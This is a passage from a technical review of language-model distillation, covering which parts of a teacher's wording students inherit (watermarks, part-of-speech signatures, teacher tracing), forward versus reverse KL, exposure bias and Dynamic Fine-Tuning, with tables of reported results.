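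Jain and colleagues suggested that the noise stops the model from fitting the exact wording, formatting and length of the training answers. Their evidence suits that claim better than the GAD paper's does. They measured overlap on training prompts, where memorised answers would show up, and the model trained with noise had clearly lower ROUGE-L and BLEU scores against the training answers. It also had a higher loss on the training data and a slightly lower loss on a different set of instructions, as one would expect if it overfitted less.

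However, the difference in answer length weakens the overlap result. With noise training, the average answer to the AlpacaEval prompts grew from 375 characters to 1,062, while the training answers averaged 270. If answers to the training prompts grew as much, and the number of n-grams is roughly proportional to the number of characters, the highest possible F1 would drop from 0.84 to 0.41. The noise-trained model could therefore have reproduced every training answer in full, kept writing, and still scored far lower. Jain and colleagues adjusted for length when they checked the answers for repetition, but not when they measured overlap.

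They did look into whether length explained the win rate, using the older LLaMA-1:

| Model | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 32.4% | 375 |
| Same model, prevented from stopping early | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| Same model, asked for a "long and comprehensive" answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| Fine-tuning with noise | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Forcing the standard model to write more helped only a little, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Asking it for fuller answers closed about half the gap, which suggests that much of the benefit came from answering in more depth than the model had learned from Alpaca's short answers. Across the four datasets that Jain and colleagues used with LLaMA-2-7B, ranking by gain in win rate gave the same order as ranking by increase in answer length, though four datasets are too few to establish much. Human raters also preferred the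 noise-trained model in 88 of the 118 comparisons that weren't ties, but they were members of the research team.

Later work makes the headline figure look less impressive. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found the original benchmark highly sensitive to response length and corrected for it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) notes that NEFTune brings no gains on a standard set of multiple-choice tests, which agrees with Jain and colleagues' own report.

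Later papers have kept using NEFTune's argument that lower overlap means less overfitting, although its result has held up less well. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) introduces a method that trains the model to predict prompts as well as answers, and reports lower BLEU overlap with the training answers as a sign of "less overfitting". Like NEFTune, it measures overlap on training prompts. Ye and colleagues draw the same conclusion from overlap on prompts the student had never seen, where lower overlap could equally mean that the student had learned less from its teacher.

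## Which parts of a teacher's wording students inherit

An overlap score counts every match between two texts, whether it comes from a habitual phrase, a heading or the topic. To find out which of these a student takes from its teacher, some researchers plant an artificial pattern in the teacher's text and look for it in the student's. Others try to identify a student's unknown teacher, which shows what survives distillation. Neither approach needs a judge to rate the answers.

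### A planted pattern

A watermark is a statistical pattern that developers put into a model's text so that a program can recognise it later. In one common design, the generating program uses the previous $k$ tokens and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random, but the same tokens and key always produce the same lists. The program then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against a red token by $e^\delta$. If the green tokens had a total probability of $g$, they now have

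$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}$$

If green tokens start with a quarter of the probability, $\delta = 1$ raises their share to 0.48 and $\delta = 2$ raises it to 0.71. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-token text has about 50 green tokens, and only about one such text in a thousand has 70 or more.

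A watermark is a good probe of what students copy. Two models may use the same phrase because of the topic or because it is good English, but neither reason explains a preference for "green" tokens, which a secret key happened to select. If a student without the key writes more green tokens than chance would produce, it must have learned the preference from the teacher's text. The preference depends only on the last $k$ tokens, so it is a short-range pattern.

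Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. The watermarked teacher wrote 640,000 passages of 256 tokens, and the student trained on them once with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is SeqKD. The student started as a copy of the teacher without the watermark, so it had little to learn besides the watermark. It then continued 5,000 news passages by plain sampling, without the watermark key.

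In the table, the p-value is the chance that text without a watermark would contain at least that many green tokens. Such text typically has a p-value of 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a text by the student looks more watermarked than one by a person.

| Preceding tokens ($k$) | Strength ($\delta$) | Median p, teacher | Median p, student | AUC, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ | 1.00 |
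| 1 | 2 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The student learned the pattern almost perfectly when it depended on no preceding tokens ($k = 0$), well when it depended on one ($k = 1$), and weakly when it depended on two ($k = 2$). This is probably because the number of green lists grows with $k$. There is a single list for $k = 0$, one for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary for $k = 1$, and one for each of about a billion token pairs for $k = 2$. The training text had only 164 million tokens, so most pairs never occurred in it.

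If so, the limit depends on the amount of data rather than being fixed at one or two tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the signal kept strengthening with more training. They also trained students to match the watermarked teacher's probabilities, and five times as much training lowered such a student's median p-value for $k = 2$ from 0.1 to 0.012. These students generally learned the watermarks about as well as the SeqKD students, so picking up short-range patterns is not unique to SeqKD.

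Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, studied how a pattern's frequency affects learning. They took a student trained on text with a $k = 1$ watermark and ranked the pairs of adjacent tokens in that text by frequency. When prompted with the start of a common watermarked pair, the student consistently continued with watermarked text. For rare pairs, it did so about as often as for pairs without the watermark. The student had evidently learned a long list of common pairs rather than the rule that generated them, since the rule would have worked for rare pairs too. The result covers one watermark setting and appears only as a chart, but it is the closest anyone has come to directly observing a student absorb "local lexical patterns".

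### Longer windows

Another watermark design leaves the average probabilities unchanged. The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a number $R$ between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest $R^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and their $R$ values are 0.9 and 0.5, the program picks the first, because 0.81 is larger than 0.25. If the $R$ values stay the same but the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, it picks the second, because 0.46 is larger than 0.35. Gu and colleagues' SeqKD students learned this watermark with an AUC of 0.98 when $R$ depended on two preceding tokens, 0.88 for three and 0.65 for four.

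*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on a reasoning model, using three preceding tokens. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved mathematics problems with the watermark switched on. Qwen2.5-3B then trained on the 2,352 solutions that passed a quality filter. The watermark was detectable in Qwen's predictions with a p-value of $2.1\times10^{-84}$, or $3.7\times10^{-110}$ when the test gave more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible.

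Each test scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions, so even a small effect can produce those numbers. By a rough calculation, the unweighted result needs an average score only 1% to 1.5% above chance. The researchers also fed the student its own training solutions and recorded which token it gave the highest probability at each position. A student that had memorised parts of those solutions would pass this test without using the pattern anywhere else. Gu and colleagues' students, by contrast, wrote new text from prompts they hadn't trained on.

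A student can evidently absorb some of its teacher's arbitrary token preferences and still improve a great deal. The student trained on TextSeal's watermarked solutions got 79.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right, up from 64.5% before training. A student trained on solutions without a watermark got 75.5%. The watermark itself is unlikely to have helped, since the groups trained on different numbers of solutions and their order changed somewhat when the researchers equalised the numbers.

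Gu and colleagues' student models also picked up patterns that didn't depend on the preceding words. One watermark chose its favoured tokens by their position in the text, using a fixed sequence of 256 sets of numbers. The SeqKD student learned it with an AUC of 1.00 when every text began at the same point in the sequence, and 0.97 when a text could begin at any of the 256 points.

Students can also inherit a teacher's repetition. The $R^{1/p}$ watermark that depends on the two preceding tokens made the teacher repeat itself, and 34% of the three-token sequences in its text were duplicates. The figure was also 34% for the SeqKD student, but only 11% for a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on human-written text, and 3% for Llama 2 without a watermark. Gu and colleagues suggest that the SeqKD student became repetitive because it had trained on whole repetitive passages. That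 would fit Kim and Rush's earlier view that sequence-level distillation passes on more than local knowledge. But the SeqKD student had also learned this watermark more strongly than the other student, and strong preferences about what follows each pair of tokens could be enough to make a model repeat itself.

### Tracing a student by its sentence shapes

A watermark is artificial, so it shows what students can inherit rather than what they usually do. Teacher tracing uses ordinary text. Wadhwa and colleagues tried to trace student models, all copies of GPT-2 (a small model from 2019), to one of five teachers. Similarity scores did barely better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.52, and the best classifiers made little use of the words themselves.

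These classifiers used part-of-speech patterns. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, then counts short runs of labels. "The cat sat on the mat" becomes determiner, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, noun. "A dog slept under a table" has the same labels, so all three of its four-label patterns match, even though the sentences share no words and so have an n-gram F1 of 0.

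Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by the 50 most common four-label patterns in their answers, then applied it to the students. For comparison, they trained another classifier on n-grams of one to four words and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the full text. The table shows the share of correct identifications, where guessing would get 0.20.

| Task | BERT | N-grams | Part-of-speech patterns |
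|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Medical summaries | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Film review summaries | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| QuaRel | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

N-grams do far better here than in a similarity score because a classifier can learn which few of them distinguish the teachers.

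Part-of-speech patterns worked better than n-grams for tracing on six of the seven tasks, by about 6 percentage points on average over all seven. A given pattern of four labels occurs much more often than a given four-word phrase, so each answer contains more evidence about patterns. That alone could explain the advantage, even if students don't inherit sentence shapes more faithfully than words. On general instructions, the task most like the chat experiment with GPT-5-Chat, the two did about equally well.

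### Do newer students show the same thing?

GPT-2 is far weaker than any model people distil today. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three newer teachers. They trained 24 students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the teachers' mathematics solutions, and kept the 19 that improved. They then gave new problems to the three teachers and a decoy model, and scored how closely each candidate's answers matched the student. They sorted each candidate's scores and calculated the share of ranks at which the true teacher's score was the highest of the four. This share would be 25% by chance.

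| True teacher | N-gram overlap | N-gram overlap, relative to the student before distillation | Likelihood, relative to the student before distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.6% | 61.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 54.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.5% | 31.6% | 99.9% |

Plain overlap is a poor guide to which teacher a student learned from. Students of GPT-OSS nearly always overlapped more with some other candidate than with their own teacher. Using the untrained student as a baseline raises identification above chance for all three teachers, though only slightly for GPT-OSS. The last column measures how much training raised the probability the student assigns to the teacher's text, and it identifies the teacher almost perfectly. For one student, 32 training examples were enough for this measure to rank the right teacher first, whichever of the three it was. But likelihood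 reflects everything about a text, so it can't show whether words, grammar or layout made the teacher identifiable.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, went back to part-of-speech patterns. Their method, SCOUT, counts patterns of three to five labels in the first 2,000 characters of each answer and averages them into a profile for each candidate teacher. It drops the 15% of patterns whose rates differ least between candidates, and measures the distance $\delta_i(S,T)$ from the student's answer to prompt $i$ to the profile of candidate $T$. The score over $N$ prompts is

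$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

where $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance from the other candidates' answers to that profile, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. The lowest score wins. Suppose a student is 0.25 from one candidate and 0.30 from another. If other models average 0.28 from the first and 0.50 from the second, with a spread of 0.10 for both, the scores are −0.3 and −2. The second candidate wins because the student is unusually close to it, even though the first is closer outright.

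The team tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all twelve models, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation. It also rejected R1 for the two original models, which had never trained on R1's text. Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier got nine of the twelve right on mathematics but only one on conversation.

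So the pattern holds for modern students, most clearly in mathematics. The conversation result depends heavily on how many patterns SCOUT drops. On one conversation set, it identified all twelve models when it dropped 10% or 15% of the patterns, but only one when it dropped none or 25%. The twelve models also share a teacher, so these successes are far from independent. A separate test gives better evidence, using 19 small students trained on conversation, with three different teachers among them. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 15 of them, and never wrongly accepted another candidate when the team removed the right teacher from the candidates.

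Answer length doesn't explain these results. SCOUT identified all 19 mathematics students, while character counts identified every student of GPT-OSS, only one in seven of Llama's, and none of Qwen3's.

### Many of the shapes are fixed phrases

Jang and colleagues list the part-of-speech patterns that best distinguish each model, and many of them come from particular words. The ten leading patterns for Qwen3-8B all come from variants of "let me", such as "Let me start", and the ten for Llama 3.3 come from headings such as "## Step 1". Llama 3 70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers. Although a part-of-speech program turns these phrases into labels, a student could reproduce the patterns by copying the phrases.

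GPT-OSS provides better evidence that students inherit grammar. It leaves out subjects and articles when it reasons, as in "Need third" and "Thus answer:". Its students wrote "Compute product", "Similarly median" and "Thus upper". The words vary but the clipped construction stays the same, so the students seem to have inherited a way of building sentences rather than a stock phrase. This may also help explain why plain n-gram overlap did so badly at finding GPT-OSS's students.

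Formatting contributes to the signature too, but when the team stripped out the markup, so that "## Step 1" became "Step 1: Define", all 19 students had still moved towards their teacher's profile. Much of the signature is near the start of an answer. Before SCOUT's scaling, the first 500 characters of stripped text showed about 79% as much movement towards the teacher as the first 2,000 characters of the original text. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that openings are among the features that distinguish models best.

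Students don't inherit all of a teacher's wording. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) used a Llama model as a judge, only to tell a Qwen teacher's answers from its student's and not to rate them. The judge was right about 66% of the time before distillation and 58% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining differences were most visible on prompts about style and format, technical questions, and prompts designed to test robustness to changes in wording.

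### Reasoning text and unusual characters

A student of a reasoning model usually trains on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers, and most of what identifies the teacher seems to be in the reasoning. Rawat and colleagues tested seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with ten candidate teachers. Their likelihood method favoured R1 in 97.2% of comparisons when it used R1's full text, but in only 0.5% when it used R1's final answers alone. R1's answers may still have a recognisable style despite the low figure, because a student trained to reason first would assign a low probability to any answer without reasoning. But the drop does show that a result can depend heavily on which part of the text is measured.

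R1's characteristic phrases mostly resemble thinking aloud, such as "Hmmm" and "Alright, so I have", two examples from Jang and colleagues. These patterns are short and tied to specific words, but they may also mark steps in the reasoning, such as pausing to check a result. Copying them could therefore be part of learning how to solve the problem, which is less plausible for a habitual opening in a chat answer.

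Students can inherit habits smaller than a word, such as a teacher's use of unusual characters. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and common symbols. Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters with plain codes in a copy of o1's answers, then measured models' loss on both versions relative to an earlier model. For four students of o1, this relative loss was 0.057 to 0.073 higher on the plain version than on the original. For nine models that probably hadn't trained on o1's text, the difference ranged from −0.073 to 0.037. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the test used only 100 problems from one source and three of the nine other models also showed a small but statistically significant difference.

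### "Local" fits better than "lexical"

Ye and colleagues' phrase "local lexical patterns" only partly describes what students inherit. Students learn preferences that depend on one or two preceding tokens, and they learn common ones best. Part-of-speech patterns of three to five labels are also local. But "lexical" leaves out headings, clipped grammar and unusual characters, and "local" leaves out patterns based on position in the text, which students can also learn.

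None of these studies compares SeqKD with GAD, but the GAD student probably inherits much of the same phrasing. It trained on 200,000 of GPT-5-Chat's answers during its warmup, whereas the students in Rawat and colleagues' test became traceable after training on 32 answers. Later reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase the traces. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen public series of models through further training. On mathematics prompts, every later version remained closer to its teacher's profile, relative to the other candidates, than the model had been before distillation. GAD's reinforcement learning should preserve the traces even better, since its reward is higher for answers that resemble the teacher's.

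Ye and colleagues could check whether the difference between their two students is lexical by replacing each word in the existing answers with its part of speech and recomputing the overlap. If the SeqKD student's lead shrank greatly, and answer length didn't explain the change, that student would have copied more of the teacher's words than the other student did, but not more of its sentence structure. If the lead stayed about the same, the SeqKD student would have copied more of the teacher's style in general.

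## Why training on teacher text may favour local wording

Ye and colleagues report that the SeqKD student used more of the teacher's phrasing and wrote worse answers, but they don't test why. There are at least five possible explanations. Some imply more shared n-grams on new prompts, while others imply only worse answers, or even fewer shared n-grams.

### A sum over tokens

Every token counts equally in the SFT loss, so a student can remove much of the loss by learning what usually follows the last few words.

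Suppose a teacher writes two sentences equally often, "the bank raised the rate" and "the court raised the fine". A student that predicts each word from only the previous two learns that "rate" and "fine" each follow "raised the" half the time, so it will sometimes write "the bank raised the fine". The teacher didn't write that sentence, although every three-word sequence in it ("the bank raised", "bank raised the" and "raised the fine") appears in the teacher's text.

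The mistake does increase the loss. For a student that uses the whole sentence, only the choice between "bank" and "court" is uncertain, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per sentence. For a student that uses only nearby words, the last word is uncertain too, and the loss is 1.39. But the extra loss comes from one word in five, and in real text such words may be much rarer.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text a language model needs to predict the next token. In long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of the predictions they tested. They conclude that standard training objectives are skewed towards short-range dependencies. But they tested only tokens that the model could predict correctly and confidently from the full text, and the shortest context they tried was 32 tokens. "Local" here therefore means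 a sentence or two, whereas the overlap figure covers runs of one to six tokens.

A more basic objection is that the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. With enough data, capacity and training, a student that minimises this loss learns the teacher's whole distribution, including that banks raise rates and courts raise fines. Any preference for local wording must therefore come from too little data, capacity or training. A 14-billion-parameter student can easily use context from more than two words back, so data and training time are the more likely limits. The watermark experiments also suggest this, since students learned common short patterns well and rare ones badly.

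Even then, the short-sighted student's overlap score is no higher than that of a perfect copy of the teacher. If teacher and student each pick a sentence at random, the perfect copy and the short-sighted student both share half of their triples with the teacher's sentence on average. The perfect copy matches the full five-word sequence half the time, and the short-sighted student only a quarter of the time. So learning local patterns can raise overlap to the level of a second answer from the teacher, but not above it. If this explains the SeqKD result, the student should overlap with the teacher's answer about as much as a second teacher answer does on pairs and triples, and less on longer sequences.

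### One answer for each prompt

At each position, SFT's target has a probability of 1 on the word the teacher happened to write and 0 on all others, as *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, write out the gradient. With $z_v$ for the score that the model gives token $v$ before turning scores into probabilities, and $p_v$ for the resulting probability,

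$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for the rest. Take a student with the four probabilities from the "So long and thanks for" example, and a teacher that wrote "all". One training step raises the score of "all" in proportion to 0.56 and lowers "the" by 0.33, "your" by 0.15 and "that" by 0.08. The best alternative gets the largest push downwards, even if the teacher very nearly chose it.

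These pushes average out over many examples. If the teacher writes "the" in a third of similar places, the average gradient for "the" is zero once the student gives it a probability of a third. The pushes average out less well when the student trains on few examples or on the same ones repeatedly. Ye's SeqKD student trained on each answer three times, with the same accidental wording every time.

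If training on a single answer per prompt did much harm, training on several should help a lot. Liu and colleagues tried three answers per prompt and got only sporadic gains. Accuracy rose slightly on one set of mathematics problems and fell from 34.1% to 33.5% on a set of difficult science questions. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, although a change of 0.6 points could easily be noise.

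A chance phrasing in the teacher's answer to one prompt won't usually recur in its answer to another, so this explanation predicts extra overlap on training prompts rather than on the new prompts in the figure.

### Covering all the teacher's modes, or only some

A mode is a region of high probability, such as one common way of answering a question. Two versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, treat modes differently. With $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student,

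$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Forward KL is the ideal SeqKD loss minus the teacher's entropy, which is constant. It is large when the student gives a low probability to text the teacher often writes. Reverse KL is large when the student often writes text the teacher wouldn't.

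Suppose the teacher answers a question with a numbered list half the time and a paragraph the other half, and almost never mixes the two. The table compares two imperfect students.

| | List | Paragraph | Jumble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student that prefers lists | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

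Forward KL favours the student that covers both modes, even though a third of its answers are jumbled, while reverse KL favours the student that mostly writes lists.

GAD belongs with the reverse-KL methods. With an ideal discriminator, the reward is $\log(q/p)$ plus a constant. Its average over the student's own answers is that constant minus the reverse KL, so raising the average reward lowers the reverse KL.

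Ye and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a toy experiment. The teacher is a distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 with several peaks (a mixture of Gaussians). The two students are single Gaussians, with one peak each, and learn only from samples. The SeqKD student spreads its probability over all the numbers, while the GAD student, trained with REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement learning algorithm), concentrates on a region it can reach. Ye and colleagues say this mode-seeking makes language model distillation more effective.

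The experiment illustrates the two divergences reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to large models. It trains a single Gaussian, which can't have two peaks however long it trains, whereas a language model can easily write lists sometimes and paragraphs at other times. Each output is also a single number, so there are no phrases to copy and no measure of whether one answer is better than another.

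Research on language models doesn't consistently favour reverse KL either. In *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small students to turn structured data into text. Forward KL beat reverse KL on all six of their measures, though only slightly, and measures that treat teacher and student symmetrically did better than both. Forward KL with the teacher's full probabilities also beat ordinary SeqKD (a BLEU of 46.2 against 45.5), so some of SeqKD's weakness there came from giving the student only the teacher's text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL after it gave a lower cross-entropy than reverse KL (2.42 against 2.70), but forward KL has an advantage in that comparison because it minimises nearly the same quantity as cross-entropy.

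The larger problem is that mode-covering predicts the opposite of the overlap figure. In the toy experiment's table, the student that spreads out gives the same kind of answer as the teacher 33% of the time, compared with 49% for the student that prefers lists. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that forward KL makes a student's choices more varied than the teacher's, and reverse KL generally makes them less varied. More varied wording should mean fewer matches, so the toy experiment, taken at face value, suggests that SeqKD should have had the lower overlap.

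Ye and colleagues could reply that the GAD student learns "reachable" modes, which needn't be the teacher's most likely ones. If the student already often uses a phrase that the teacher uses occasionally, it may keep the phrase and match the teacher only occasionally. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) provide some support for this in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*. They call the distinction between mode-covering and mode-seeking coarse because it doesn't explain which tokens a student learns or how quickly. They prove that the gradient of reverse KL can almost vanish while student and teacher are still far apart, and that training with it favours tokens the student already finds likely. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that forward and reverse KL lead to the same student only with enough capacity and perfect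 optimisation, which large models rarely have. So the GAD student's lower overlap may result from incomplete learning rather than a better choice of modes.

### Continuing its own text

A SeqKD student trains only on the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Once the student has written "the bank raised the fine", it must continue from a sentence that appeared in no training answer, and any more mistakes take it further from the training text. If an answer had a 1% chance at each token of first departing from that text, 63% of answers would have done so by the hundredth token.

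Ye and colleagues cite exposure bias, a common argument for on-policy training. It can explain why SeqKD answers are worse, especially long ones. But exposure bias alone should reduce overlap with the teacher's phrasing, because once a student strays from what the teacher would write, it should share fewer phrases with the teacher.

Exposure bias could contribute to overlap in combination with short-range learning. Once the student's answer departs from the teacher's text, the full text is unfamiliar but the last two or three words usually aren't, so the student might fall back on stock phrases. Nobody seems to have tested this on Ye's student models. One test would be to compute overlap separately for the first and last parts of each answer. If exposure bias matters, the SeqKD student's overlap should fall further behind that of a second teacher answer towards the end.

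### The reward hidden in the loss

Ye and colleagues cite two papers when they say that fine-tuning memorises local patterns. One of them, *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), rewrites supervised fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning.

A policy gradient, the usual update in reinforcement learning, averages over answers that the model itself writes and weights each one by its reward $r$:

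$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The SFT gradient for a training answer $y^*$ contains no such average. To introduce one, Wu and colleagues write it as a sum over all possible answers in which only $y^*$ counts, then multiply and divide each term by $p(y \mid x)$:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

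Comparing the two formulas shows that SFT implicitly gives a reward of $1/p(y^* \mid x)$ for reproducing the training answer exactly, and zero for anything else. The reward is larger when the student assigns the answer a lower probability. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and leads the student to overfit to rare exact matches.

Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token:

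$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\,\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. This cancels the $1/p$ for each token.

The algebra is correct, but the word "reward" makes the effect sound larger than it is. The student writes an unlikely answer only with probability $p$, which cancels the $1/p$ on average. The upward push on the score of the teacher's token is $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT.

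| Student's probability for the token | Implicit reward | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

From the second row to the third, the implicit reward grows fiftyfold, while the SFT push only doubles. SFT pushes hardest on tokens the student assigns low probability, whereas DFT has almost no effect on them.

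DFT can help a great deal. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five sets of problems. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
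| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 on a common test of code generation before fine-tuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. On factual questions, however, accuracy was 31.2% before fine-tuning, 36.6% after SFT and 30.1% after DFT. The student finds the tokens that state an unfamiliar fact unlikely, so DFT barely teaches it that fact.

Liu and colleagues tested DFT on a mixture of general instructions and got less favourable results. DFT beat SFT on three Qwen3 models, by 9 points on the 4-billion-parameter one, but scored lower than SFT on OLMo 2 7B (27.1 against 28.0) and Llama 3.1 8B (22.4 against 26.7). Their own method, ProFit, skips every token whose probability is below a threshold. Its results were similarly uneven. It beat SFT by 10.9 points on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but by about half a point or less on OLMo and Llama. Most of the Qwen gain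 came from two tests on which SFT had made the model worse. The benefit of ignoring unlikely tokens therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

This explanation relates most directly to wording of the five. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro mark which tokens in several answers carried the reasoning and which were interchangeable, and found that most of the low-probability tokens were interchangeable. Wu and colleagues looked at the tokens that DFT had fitted least and found mainly commas and words such as "the" and "let". If SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, and many of those are matters of style, SeqKD should teach a student the teacher's style quickly. A teacher's habits also recur on new prompts, so this explanation predicts the kind of overlap in the figure.

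SFT's training updates balance out on average once the student uses each word as often as the teacher does, so SFT doesn't necessarily copy too much. DFT, averaged over the teacher's choices, instead favours a student that always writes the teacher's most likely word. Such a student overlaps with the teacher more than one with the same word probabilities as the teacher would. DFT could therefore produce better answers with more overlap, but it could also reduce overlap because it hardly teaches phrases the student rarely uses. Wu and colleagues report token probabilities but not n-gram overlap, so their results don't show which effect is larger or that SFT memorises phrases.

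### Fresh student text isn't always better

If off-policy text were the whole problem, a student should do best when it trains on answers it has just written. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tested this on 17 teacher-student pairs. They trained one version of each student on new answers it wrote throughout training, and another on a fixed set of answers the student had written beforehand. Both versions learned from the teacher's token probabilities, with the same objective, prompts and length limits.

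At the end of training, the fixed answers gave higher accuracy on competition mathematics for 14 of the 17 pairs, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and lower accuracy for the other three, by at most 2.6 points. The advantage of fixed answers tended to be larger when the student and teacher initially agreed less about which tokens were likely (a correlation of −0.73).

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's fixed answers with the teacher's for two teacher-student pairs and left everything else unchanged, accuracy fell. So training on the student's own text has some benefit, even if that text isn't generated afresh during training. Fixed answers are enough only if the student is reasonably good at the start. With a base model, which had no instruction tuning, fresh answers worked better. These experiments used white-box access and mathematics problems, so the results could differ for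 SeqKD on chat.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that as a student's answer gets longer, it can become off-policy for the teacher, drifting into text the teacher would never have written, where the teacher's guidance is less useful. Others have found the same problem. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) reports that the teacher's probabilities distinguish less and less between good and bad tokens as an answer goes on, and *O2PD* (2026) trains on only the first 20% of each answer. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), when a teacher took over from students that had begun repeating themselves, it continued the repetition in 93% of cases.

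Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, describe an on-policy failure that resembles the complaint about SeqKD. A Qwen3 base model and its teacher ended their answers with different special markers. Training suppressed the student's marker but didn't teach the student to use the teacher's, so its answers became long and repetitive. Throughout, the student's predictions of likely next tokens stayed close to the teacher's. The problem disappeared when the two markers were made the same. The case shows that close local agreement and bad answers can also occur together in on-policy training, although the agreement here was in next-token predictions rather than n-gram overlap.

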